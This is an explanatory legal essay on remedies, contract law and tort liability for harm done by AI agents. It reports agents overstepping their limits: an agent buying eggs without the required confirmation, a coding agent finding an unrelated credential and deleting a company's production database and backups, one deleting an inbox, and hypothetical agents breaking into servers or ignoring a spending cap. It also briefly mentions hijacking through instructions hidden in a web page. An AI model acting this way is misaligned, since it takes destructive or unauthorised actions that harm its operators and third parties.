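# Legal remedies for harm done by AI agents, and whether they deter the agent

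## What can the law do after an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps and with little human direction. Businesses and individuals use agents to buy goods, answer customers, manage email, and write and run code. When one of these actions harms somebody, a court can reverse a transaction, award compensation, order someone to act or to stop, or impose punishment. All four responses fall on people and companies. An AI system is not a legal person anywhere, so nobody can sue it and it owns nothing a court could take.

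Courts have long used the same remedies for harm done by employees and other human agents. These remedies also help prevent harm, because an employee who expects dismissal, a lawsuit or prison has a reason to behave well. When an AI agent causes harm, compensating the victim is largely a matter of finding the right person to pay. It is uncertain whether the law also gives the agent any reason to behave well.

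### The agent and the people around it

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model plans the work and picks each step, and ordinary programs called tools carry it out, for example by searching the web, querying a database or making a payment. A human decides what to do with the text a chatbot produces, whereas an agent acts directly. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records the discussions of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The group found no agreed definition of an agent, but it settled on the features that matter for liability, which are autonomy, planning, and the ability to change things in the world.

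The same group counted seven kinds of participant, from the makers of individual tools to the people an agent's actions affect, but a list of four is enough for most purposes. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator deploys the agent and gives it its permissions. The user sets it a task. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect. When a customer types a request into an online shop's service agent, the customer is the user and the shop is the operator. Someone who runs an agent on her own email account is both operator and user.

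For example, in February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's agent Operator (the name is unrelated to the role just described) to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards saved, and walked away from the computer. A few minutes later his phone showed a purchase. By Fowler's account, in a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, the agent had found eggs at $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had never told the agent to buy anything. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before every purchase, and the company conceded that it had fallen short of that safeguard.

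OpenAI was the developer here, Fowler was both operator and user, and Instacart and the shop were third parties who could not have known that anything was wrong.

### The four remedies

A remedy is anything a court can do for someone who has suffered harm or faces it. This broad definition comes from *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019), which uses "robots" to include software. The law of remedies determines what the winner of a dispute gets, after other branches of law have determined who wins.

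Reversal puts the parties back where they were before the act. A court can set a contract aside, which lawyers call rescission, and the goods and the money go back. The parties can also agree in advance to allow reversal. The IMDA group imagined a company whose agents buy supplies all week while a human reviews the purchases only at the end of the week. Such a company might write into its contracts a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. Related remedies take away what the wrongdoer gained. A thief must give back a stolen car even if he values it more than its owner does, and a firm that profits from someone else's trade secret may have to hand over the profit, including profit that the secret's owner would never have made.

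Compensation is money paid for a loss that is not itself undone. It is meant to put the victim in the position she would have been in if the wrong had not happened, and it is the usual result of a successful lawsuit.

The third remedy is an order, or injunction. It usually tells the defendant to stop doing something, and occasionally to do something; American courts have used injunctions to reform whole prisons. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court and faces a penalty. When an AI agent causes the trouble, the order goes to a company, whose engineers must then change the software to comply. Lemley and Casey expected this to be hard, partly because a robot could not obey an order that nobody had put into code. That obstacle is smaller for agents built on language models, which take instructions in plain English, but it remains, since Fowler's agent bought the eggs despite a built-in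 requirement to ask first.

Punishment covers fines, prison and punitive damages. Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss because the conduct deserves condemnation. When a court punishes, it focuses less on what the victim needs than on what the defendant did and what others might do if the conduct went unpunished.

### Which harms can a court repair?

How much legal remedies help depends on the harm. If an order of eggs has not left the warehouse, someone can cancel it and the card company can return the money, leaving almost no harm. Once a courier has delivered the eggs, a refund is still possible, but someone has to pay for the eggs and the driver's time.

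Other losses cannot be undone but can be valued in money. In one of the real incidents behind the Singapore discussions, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, the live one the business runs on, despite safeguards. Suppose the company has a backup and is trading again after three days. No court can give back those days, but an accountant can estimate what the company would have earned in them, and a court can award that sum.

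Money does not repair some harms. The main hypothetical from IMDA's working group involves one. Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The document with her details is stored with a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the provider's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves. Money can make up for the provider's extra downtime and the customers' stolen funds, but it cannot make the documents private again. Even if a court orders websites to take down copies, people who have already read them will still know what they contain.

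Courts also award money to the family after a death, though it can't undo the loss. Lemley and Casey cite several studies in which juries disagreed about how to turn the severity of an injury into dollars. Damages fall short, too, when a loss is easy to price but exceeds the defendant's entire wealth. Lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to pay "judgment-proof". Lemley and Casey expected more such defendants as AI became easier to build, which would push claimants to pursue the manufacturer instead of the owner. Even then, claimants could recover only as much as the manufacturer was able to pay.

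Whether a loss can be reversed often depends on preparation and speed. A backup can reduce a permanent loss to a few days' disruption, while a purchase that could have been cancelled at first may be impossible to undo a week later because someone has used or resold the goods. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for fellow actuaries, Li notes that when an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, the deletion was immediate and irreversible. Li adds that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. A claimant who cannot show this will struggle to recover damages, even for a loss that is easy to value.

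### Repairing the loss and preventing the next one

Kolt (2026) writes in *Governing AI Agents* that liability for harm done by AI agents compensates the injured and gives developers and operators a reason to be more careful. A single payment often does both, so it is easy to miss that liability can achieve one without the other.

The 1984 Ohio case *French v Dwiggins* shows the gap between compensating for harm and deterring it. The case arose from a fatal motorcycle accident, at about the time a new statute widened what plaintiffs could recover for a wrongful death. The court reasoned that nobody could have expected the defendant to behave differently because of the change. The size of an award matters a great deal to the bereaved but has very little effect on what people do in the seconds before a crash.

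Suppose an AI agent wipes a customer's records and the operator's insurer pays the customer in full. The payment compensates the customer, but the risk of another deletion depends on whether the insurer raises the premium, whether the operator narrows the agent's permissions, and whether the developer hears about the incident. If none of that happens, the same model keeps running with the same permissions. Lemley and Casey thought compensation was perhaps the easiest part of remedies law to apply to robots, because someone built the machine and someone owns it. They thought deterrence was harder, because any effect on the machine itself would depend entirely on its code.

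The goals of compensating victims and making companies careful can also conflict when lawmakers choose a rule. Some members of the IMDA group favored strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, because victims would no longer have to work out which of several companies had made the mistake. Others objected that the rule treats a firm that tested its agent thoroughly just like one that did not. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a firm that pays for every accident still saves money by having fewer of them. Still, a rule that gets victims paid does not necessarily make companies more careful. Fines can have the opposite problem, since they may frighten a company into better conduct, but the money goes to the state instead of the victim.

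### Why the AI system is never the defendant

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) surveyed the law and found that AI systems count as objects everywhere that lawmakers or courts have ruled on the question. When an object does damage, a court looks for a subject to hold liable, such as the manufacturer of a defective product or the owner of an animal. If there is none, the event is an "act of God" and the victim bears the loss.

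A US federal appeals court remarked in 1984, in a case that Lemley and Casey cite, that "robots cannot be sued." American case law does contain suits named after objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* from 1828. Alexander and colleagues explain that such a suit lets a court decide who may have the wine when the owner is absent or unknown, without holding the casks responsible. Even if robots could be sued, there would be little to collect. The only robot with money that Lemley and Casey could think of was a shopping program with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin, which the Swiss police seized after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport.

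In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and has duties of her own. For now, an AI agent is legally closer to a tool than to an agent in this sense. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt notes that its drafters prefaced this with the words "at present," which leaves room for a different rule later.

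A company can own property and be sued even though it is not a human being. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman corporation to the Hindu idol, have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the position of responsibility. Some scholars propose giving AI systems legal status of their own, while Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can give legal effect to what an AI system does without making it a legal person.

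Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), explain why the law looks to people instead in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start from a loophole in the many legal rules that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. In the United States, for instance, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. AI programs, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability requires an intention, a company could escape it by handing the work to software.

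Ayres and Balkin propose two methods that judges already use. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and measure the program's conduct against an outside standard, usually reasonable care. Either way, responsibility falls on the people and companies that designed the program, trained it, deployed it or hosted it for others, who are, they write, "always the real parties in interest." So nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A business whose AI agent signs a contract cannot object that it did not know what the agent was doing.

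A presumption about foreseeable consequences closes this loophole well when an agent did roughly what its operator wanted. It does not cover the situation that most troubled the Singapore group, where an agent departs from its instructions in a way that nobody foresaw.

The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because a harsher rule would frighten people out of lawful and valuable conduct, above all speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for leniency does not apply to an AI program, because fear of liability does not chill it. That seems right for the programs they describe. But liability deters harmful conduct through the same fear, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter such a program from deleting a database either.

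After the egg purchase, OpenAI told Fowler that it had begun to tighten the agent's confirmation requirements. No judge had ordered this. If the agent's conduct improved, it was because people at the company changed the software, not because the law deterred the agent. Refunds, damages, injunctions and fines each put pressure on a person or company that may or may not be able to change the software, so it matters whose conduct each remedy changes.

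## When can a deal made by an AI agent be undone?

Suppose an architecture studio uses an AI agent to buy office equipment and instructs it to spend no more than $5,000 on any one order. The studio needs two workstations at $2,000 each. The agent orders forty, for $80,000, from an online dealer that doesn't know about the limit. Unless the studio can reverse the purchase, it is left with 38 workstations it doesn't need.

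The studio almost certainly has a contract for the forty workstations, even though nobody there decided to buy them.

### Whose contract is it?

Legislatures dealt with contracts that no human had decided on well before language models existed. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a template for American state laws completed in 1999, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 covers "electronic agents," programs that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions," in the words of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the template. A program and a person can also form one. A contract normally requires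 an intention to make it, and the drafters explained in their official comments that this intention comes from programming the machine and using it.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but not who the parties are. A court decides that under section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of her employees and of her electronic agent, which the comments describe as a tool. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when stock runs low.

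The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, has a similar rule. A contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The provision does not explain when an action is attributable to a person, so courts must look to other law.

The 1999 drafters had in mind programs that could do only what their preset instructions allowed. But they foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court could therefore decide that a language model falls outside that definition. It probably won't, because every buyer with an AI agent could then back out of any order that turned out badly.

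The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, expressly covers newer systems that may respond differently to the same input. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding to whom a system's action is attributed. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the Model Law gives factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

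Under article 8 of the Model Law, the other side may not rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Some members of IMDA's Singapore working group suggested that anyone who uses an AI agent has foreseen and accepted the risk, because everyone knows that agents behave unpredictably. That argument would make the first condition very hard to meet. But UNCITRAL directs courts to consider the particular action, and a studio can expect its agent to make mistakes without expecting it to order forty workstations. The second condition is harder for the studio to meet, because a dealer that supplies firms of every size would have little reason to suspect a mistake in an order for forty machines at the normal price. The studio might not have article 8 to rely on anyway, since the Model Law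 has no force until a country enacts it and the article is optional even then.

### Why a secret spending limit rarely helps

If a human buyer at the studio had placed the order, a court would apply the law of agency and ask what authority the buyer had. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to approach AI agents in much the same way.

Actual authority is permission that the principal, here the studio, has given the agent. It can be express, like a typed instruction or a permission setting, or implied, as when a user repeatedly lets an agent perform a kind of task without stepping in. The studio's express limit rules out an $80,000 order, though the studio would find that limit harder to rely on if it had let several $7,000 orders pass without complaint. Open-ended goals leave an agent's authority less clear than numerical limits do. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent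 to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks whether the agent may use any platform or must respect unstated limits.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led others to believe. The studio opened an account with the dealer, stored its card and delivery address there, and let the agent use the account. If the dealer therefore reasonably believed that the agent could place the order, the order binds the studio, whatever limits the studio had privately set for the agent. The dealer had no way to discover a private limit, while the studio could have mentioned it or asked the dealer to block large orders. If secret limits could undo a sale, a dishonest buyer could invent one whenever it no longer wanted a purchase.

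The answer changes if the studio registered its limit with the dealer, or if the order was so strange that a sensible dealer would have checked it. An order of four hundred workstations for a firm of six people might be strange enough, though an order of forty probably isn't.

This assumes that software can have authority. If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, as the *Restatement of Agency* does, the operator fares worse. An employee can exceed her authority because she and her employer are different people, but whatever a tool produces is its user's own act, so the $5,000 limit becomes irrelevant. The studio is therefore better off under agency law, which at least lets it argue that the dealer should have been suspicious, though on ordinary facts it loses under either approach.

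An operator can also lose a good defense by its own later conduct. Under the doctrine of ratification, the law treats a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act as having authorized it. A principal cannot ratify only part of a deal. If the dealer had known about the limit, the studio could refuse the order, but if it kept the two workstations it needed and sent back the other 38, it might ratify the purchase of all 40. The safe course is to reject the whole order as soon as anyone notices it, leave the boxes sealed, and negotiate for two machines separately.

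The law is less certain for consumers. Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled whether a shopper has notice of terms, or gives informed consent to them, when her agent clicks "I agree" on a page she never sees. The purchase itself is less doubtful. When an agent ordered eggs through Geoffrey Fowler's account, the order probably bound him.

### Mispriced trades and the programmer's mind

A party can sometimes get out of a binding contract because of a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the fullest judicial treatment of mistakes in contracts made by software.

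Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also a market-maker there, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other users can always find someone to trade with. A program set Quoine's offers by copying prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but neglected to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Because Quoine had done about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, the supply of offers dwindled over the next six days.

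Two customers had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions against the remaining offers, flagged them as possibly unable to repay, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its software needed a price to work from even when the exchange showed no offers, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

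In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day, canceled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's first obstacle was its own terms, under which a filled order was "irreversible." Quoine argued that this clause bound only its customers, but the court disagreed. The court also refused to recognize an unwritten right to cancel abnormal trades, because that would have contradicted the clause. Quoine had warned on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value," but the courts found that the warning had never become part of the contract.

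The remaining ground was mistake, and Singapore law has two versions of that doctrine for cases where only one side is mistaken. Under the common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. Under equity, a second body of judge-made rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both versions depend on what the other side knew, and neither B2C2 nor the two customers knew the trades were happening.

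Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, where nobody would have paid 10 bitcoin for an ether. The majority called the exercise "wholly artificial," because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. The programs were also deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. What B2C2's software did on April 19 followed from what Boonen had written earlier, so the court looked to what Boonen knew. It asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to exploit the mistake. The inquiry covered the period from programming until the trades took place. A programmer who learned of the error during that period and left the software running to profit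 from it would have had the necessary knowledge.

The trial judge accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software working and never considered it a real possibility that anybody would trade at it. His choice was opportunistic but not sinister. The Singapore Court of Appeal added that the customers' mistake was not of a kind that could undo the contracts. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a deal, not its terms. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for breaching its agreement with B2C2. But the judge did not order Quoine to return the coins, because Bitcoin had risen so far by the time of the trial that the judge thought such an order would be too hard on Quoine. B2C2 was left to claim damages.

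One judge dissented and, as IMDA recounts, would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the facts could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a gross error. That test is more intuitive for a price 250 times too high, but IMDA objects that it makes a deal's validity depend on what a court later finds commercially reasonable. The majority's test has a different weakness, which matters more for AI agents. It works only because a deterministic program does what its programmer told it to do. The developers of a language model may never have thought about workstations, cryptocurrency or whatever else an agent built on it ends up trading. A court that looks for knowledge in their minds will usually find none, so a company could profit from obvious mistakes as long as its AI agent accepted them.

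The architecture studio would have a weak case under either test. It got the price and the number of machines stated in the order. Its mistake was to assume that its agent would obey the limit, much as the customers assumed that the exchange would work. The dealer had no reason to suspect a mistake, and a reasonable trader would not consider an order for forty workstations at the normal price a gross error.

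The case would be harder to judge if the dealer also sold through an AI agent, and that agent had logged a remark that the order looked like a mistake. The studio would argue that the remark proves the dealer knew. But a model generated the remark, and IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. No court has had to decide whether such a remark means that the dealer knew.

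Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on cancellation rights in advance, which Quoine failed to do. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated deals between companies, though the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May 2026. But cancellation rights tend to go to the side with more bargaining power. A large buyer can insist on a right to cancel anything its agent orders, and a small supplier may have to accept it.

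### Rights to correct an error or change one's mind

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers errors, and it appears to fit the studio's case. A person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the resulting deal if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. A seller cannot remove this right by contract.

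The rule protects a human who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's website. It covers only individuals and only their own errors, so the studio is excluded if it is a company. The drafters' comments class an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which the rule does not cover. A consumer might reply that her agent's acts count as hers under section 9, so its errors should too. Even if a court accepted this, most online shops show a confirmation page before taking an order, which offers a chance to correct the error even if only the agent reads it.

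Another part of section 10 helps a party that followed an agreed procedure for catching errors when the other side did not. Suppose the studio and the dealer had agreed that both would check every order against a $5,000 ceiling. If the studio's system ran its check and missed the problem, but the dealer skipped a check that would have caught it, the studio could argue for canceling the order. The dealer could answer that the rule covers only errors in transmission, and that this order arrived as the agent sent it. If neither part applies, then under the Act the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern.

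Consumer cancellation rights are more useful because they usually require no reason. In the European Union, a consumer who buys goods online generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the contract, whether she changed her mind or her agent misunderstood her, although she may have to pay for the return. Some goods are excluded, including food that spoils quickly, so Fowler would probably have had to keep the eggs even in Europe. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases. Its three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales made at a buyer's home or at temporary premises, and most American online shoppers depend on the shop's own returns policy. The studio has no such cancellation right in the EU or the United States because it is a business.

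### Unshipped, delivered, resold

To calculate the studio's loss, assume it keeps the two workstations it needs and tries to get rid of the other 38. The dealer paid $1,700 for each machine and sells it for $2,000. Each would sell for $1,500 second-hand.

If the studio notices before the machines ship, it may be able to withdraw the order without a legal argument. Under their terms, many online sellers accept an order only when they dispatch it, so the studio can withdraw until then. If the dealer has already accepted, it can hold the studio to the contract. An American dealer that could have supplied other customers as well can claim its lost profit from the studio, which is $300 on each of 38 machines, or $11,400. In practice, many dealers would cancel the order without charge to keep a customer.

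After delivery, the studio owes the full price because the order appeared to be authorized. It could sell the surplus machines second-hand at a loss of $500 each, or $19,000 in all. If the dealer accepts returns for a 20% fee, the studio does better to return them and lose $15,200 plus freight. The dealer bears the loss only if it knew of the limit or should have questioned the order. The studio can then reject all forty machines, and the dealer pays for the wasted shipping and any drop in the machines' value.

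Suppose instead that the studio also lets the agent sell unwanted equipment, and before anyone notices, it sells the 38 machines to strangers for $57,000. Buyers who paid in good faith will normally keep them, so the dealer can recover only money. The studio owes the dealer $76,000 for those machines and received $57,000 from selling them, so it loses $19,000. If the dealer had known of the limit, it could not enforce the price, but it could still claim the $57,000, since the studio has no right to profit from machines it refuses to pay for. That would be $7,600 less than the dealer had paid for them.

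The ground for undoing a contract can also affect people who later buy the goods. In Singapore and England, a contract void for mistake never transfers ownership, so the original seller may be able to reclaim the goods from an innocent buyer. If the contract is only voidable, an innocent person who buys the goods before anyone cancels it keeps them.

### Card, bank transfer, cryptocurrency

Getting a payment back does not undo the contract. If the studio's bank returned the $80,000, the studio would still owe the dealer the price, and the dealer could sue for it.

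A card payment is the easiest of the three to reverse. In a chargeback, the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank under the card network's rules. The accepted reasons include fraud and goods that never arrived or were not as described, but not an agent ignoring its owner's spending limit. Once the machines have arrived, the dealer can contest the chargeback with records showing the studio's account, card and address, and it will probably win. Resale of the goods weakens the studio's case. US law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but a charge is not unauthorized if the person who made it had apparent authority, so the studio faces the same obstacle with the bank as with the dealer.

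A chargeback helps most if the dealer goes bankrupt before shipping anything. The studio gets its $80,000 back from the card system, and the dealer's bank bears the loss if it cannot recover the money from the dealer.

With a bank transfer, the studio would bear that loss. Once the dealer's bank has accepted a transfer, the studio's bank can ask for the money back but generally cannot take it without the recipient's consent. The studio would become one of the bankrupt dealer's creditors and might recover nothing. It would also have little claim against its own bank, because the agent had the right credentials and American law generally lets a bank rely on a business customer's payment order if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure. If the dealer is solvent, the method of payment does not change who owes what, but after a transfer the studio has to persuade or sue a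 dealer who already has its money.

No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment sent directly from one owner to another. A court can order a dealer it can reach to send the coins back, but if the recipient is anonymous or the address is wrong, the studio loses everything it sent. Quoine could reverse B2C2's trades only because the coins were still in accounts on its own exchange. Even when a refund is possible, the price may have changed, and the parties may disagree about whether the dealer owes coins or dollars.

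American consumers who pay by debit card or from a bank account have a protection that the studio lacks. Under Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, a bank must refund most or all of an "unauthorized" transfer if the consumer reports it in time. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. This is more generous than the credit card rule, under which apparent authority is enough to defeat the claim. But a consumer who gives someone her card or login is responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them, even if the person spends more than she allowed. For example, if a father lends his son a debit card for a $20 purchase and the son makes a $200 one instead, the bank does not have to refund it.

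How this applies to AI agents is unsettled. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the consumer initiated the payment herself. If it treats the company that runs the agent as the initiator, the exception applies because she gave that company her login. Either way, she bears the loss. She has a better claim if the agent used a card she never gave it, or if a thief hijacked it with instructions hidden in a web page. In a hijacking, the thief initiates the payment without her authority and she gains nothing from it, but her bank could still argue that the payment came from software to which she had given her login. US regulators have treated a transfer as unauthorized when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then uses it. Extending that protection to a consumer whose software was tricked would be a modest step, but she cannot count on her bank to do so.

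### The agent's share of the loss

However the studio's case ends, the loss falls on the studio, the dealer or a bank, not on the AI agent. Whether the studio could pass its loss on to the developer depends on tort law and on the liability caps common in software contracts. A human buyer who ignored the limit could owe the studio compensation, and one who claimed authority she did not have could also owe the dealer. The AI agent owned neither the money nor the machines, and it had no commission to lose if the deal was cancelled.

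The refund also doesn't change how the agent handles the next order. Someone at the studio has to do that, and the easiest way is to give the agent a payment card that declines any charge above $5,000.

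## What must a victim prove to win damages in tort?

Undoing a contract helps only the people who made it. A stranger whose servers an agent breaks into, or whose business stops because an agent deleted somebody else's files, usually has to sue in tort, the branch of law that awards damages for wrongful harm whether or not the parties had a contract. The claimant has to choose a type of claim and prove every element of it, so showing that an agent caused the harm is not enough.

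### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the main database of PocketOS, a small American company. Its customers, mostly car rental firms, use its software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The next day the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took a single command to Railway, which hosted the data.

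According to a post on the blog site bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data, without requiring confirmation.

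The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some of the rental firms from doing business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but within days its chief executive told Crane that it had. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. So the lasting loss was working time and missed business.

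PocketOS would first seek a remedy under its contracts with Cursor and Railway. The rental firms are a better example for tort law, because they had probably never dealt with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Suppose one rental firm sues all three companies.

### Was anyone careless?

Negligence is the usual claim for accidents. The rental firm must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. It must also show that the breach caused the loss and that this kind of loss was foreseeable.

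Courts readily accept a duty not to injure people or damage their property, so the parties in those cases mostly argue about breach. American judges often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a firm's agent performs 10,000 tasks a year, and each carries a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking a stranger's property worth $200,000. The expected harm is $2,000 a year. A confirmation prompt that costs $500 a year and prevents 80% of the accidents would avoid $1,600 of that harm, so the firm is careless if it leaves the prompt out. Once the prompt is in place, paying someone $60,000 a year to watch the agent would avoid at most the remaining $400, so a court would not expect it.

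A firm that installs the prompt but skips the watcher has taken the care the law requires. Its agent will still damage someone's property eventually, and the owner will lose a negligence claim because nobody was careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Cars raise the same problem, since careful drivers sometimes hit people, but a court can examine what a driver did in the seconds before a crash. With an agent, people may have made the careful decisions months before the harmful act.

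Breach is easier to prove in the PocketOS case because simple precautions were missing. Railway could have delayed deletions or asked for confirmation, and it has since broadened a policy that holds deleted data for 48 hours. American courts generally do not let a claimant use such a change to prove earlier carelessness. But the next hosting company that loses a customer's data this way will find it harder to argue that the precaution is unusual.

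Part of causation is also easy to prove. The deletion required an agent that would search for a credential, a credential left where it could find one, powers far wider than the credential's purpose, and a system that deleted on command. The data would have survived if any one of these had been missing, and the law accepts that a loss can have several causes. The claim against Anthropic is the hard one, because the rental firm would have to identify something careless in how Anthropic trained or tested the model, then show that doing it properly would have prevented this particular command. Anthropic holds most of the evidence, and even Anthropic may not know whether more care would have prevented the command.

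Scholars disagree about how foreseeability applies to AI agents. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that language models make the requirement hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict a particular error and a user cannot predict the route an agent will take. The legal scholar Anat Lior, whom Yao discusses, answers that courts can ask whether the general class of failure was foreseeable, even if the particular instance was not. Older cases support Lior's view. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp left by an open manhole exploded and burned a boy. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. Deleting the wrong data is by now a well-known kind of accident with coding agents. Most users would be less likely to expect an agent to break into a stranger's server to book a class, so a claim against the user would be weaker. Yao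 argues more persuasively that general foreseeability helps establish a duty but does not help a court divide the blame among several defendants.

In California, a statute known as AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the elements of the tort.

### Losses that are only financial

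Even if the rental firm proved carelessness, its claim would probably fail, because the firm lost bookings but the deletion injured nobody and damaged no cars. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the claimant's person or property, and American and English courts generally refuse to award damages for it in negligence.

The 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* shows which losses a victim of carelessness can recover. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelmaker's furnace. The steelmaker recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on four more melts while the power was off. The same carelessness caused all three losses, but only the first two followed from damage to the steelmaker's property.

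The usual justification for the rule is that one mistake can cause a great many people to lose money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover damages for lost business. An agent that takes down a large cloud provider could interrupt far more businesses than a gas leak, so judges who fear unlimited liability have little reason to relax the rule for agents. The rule has exceptions, such as when a defendant carelessly gives someone false information to rely on in business, but none obviously covers a claim against Cursor by a car rental firm it had never heard of.

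The firm can best reply that its reservation records were its property and the agent destroyed them. If that is right, it can recover lost profits, as happened with the metal in the furnace. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether erasing data counts as damaging property. Railway also returned the data, so the firm's remaining claim is for a day or so without access, which looks much more like the power cut than the spoiled metal.

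### Is the agent a defective product?

Product liability is a form of strict liability, so even a careful manufacturer must pay for harm that a defect in its product causes. The claimant has to prove the defect instead of proving carelessness.

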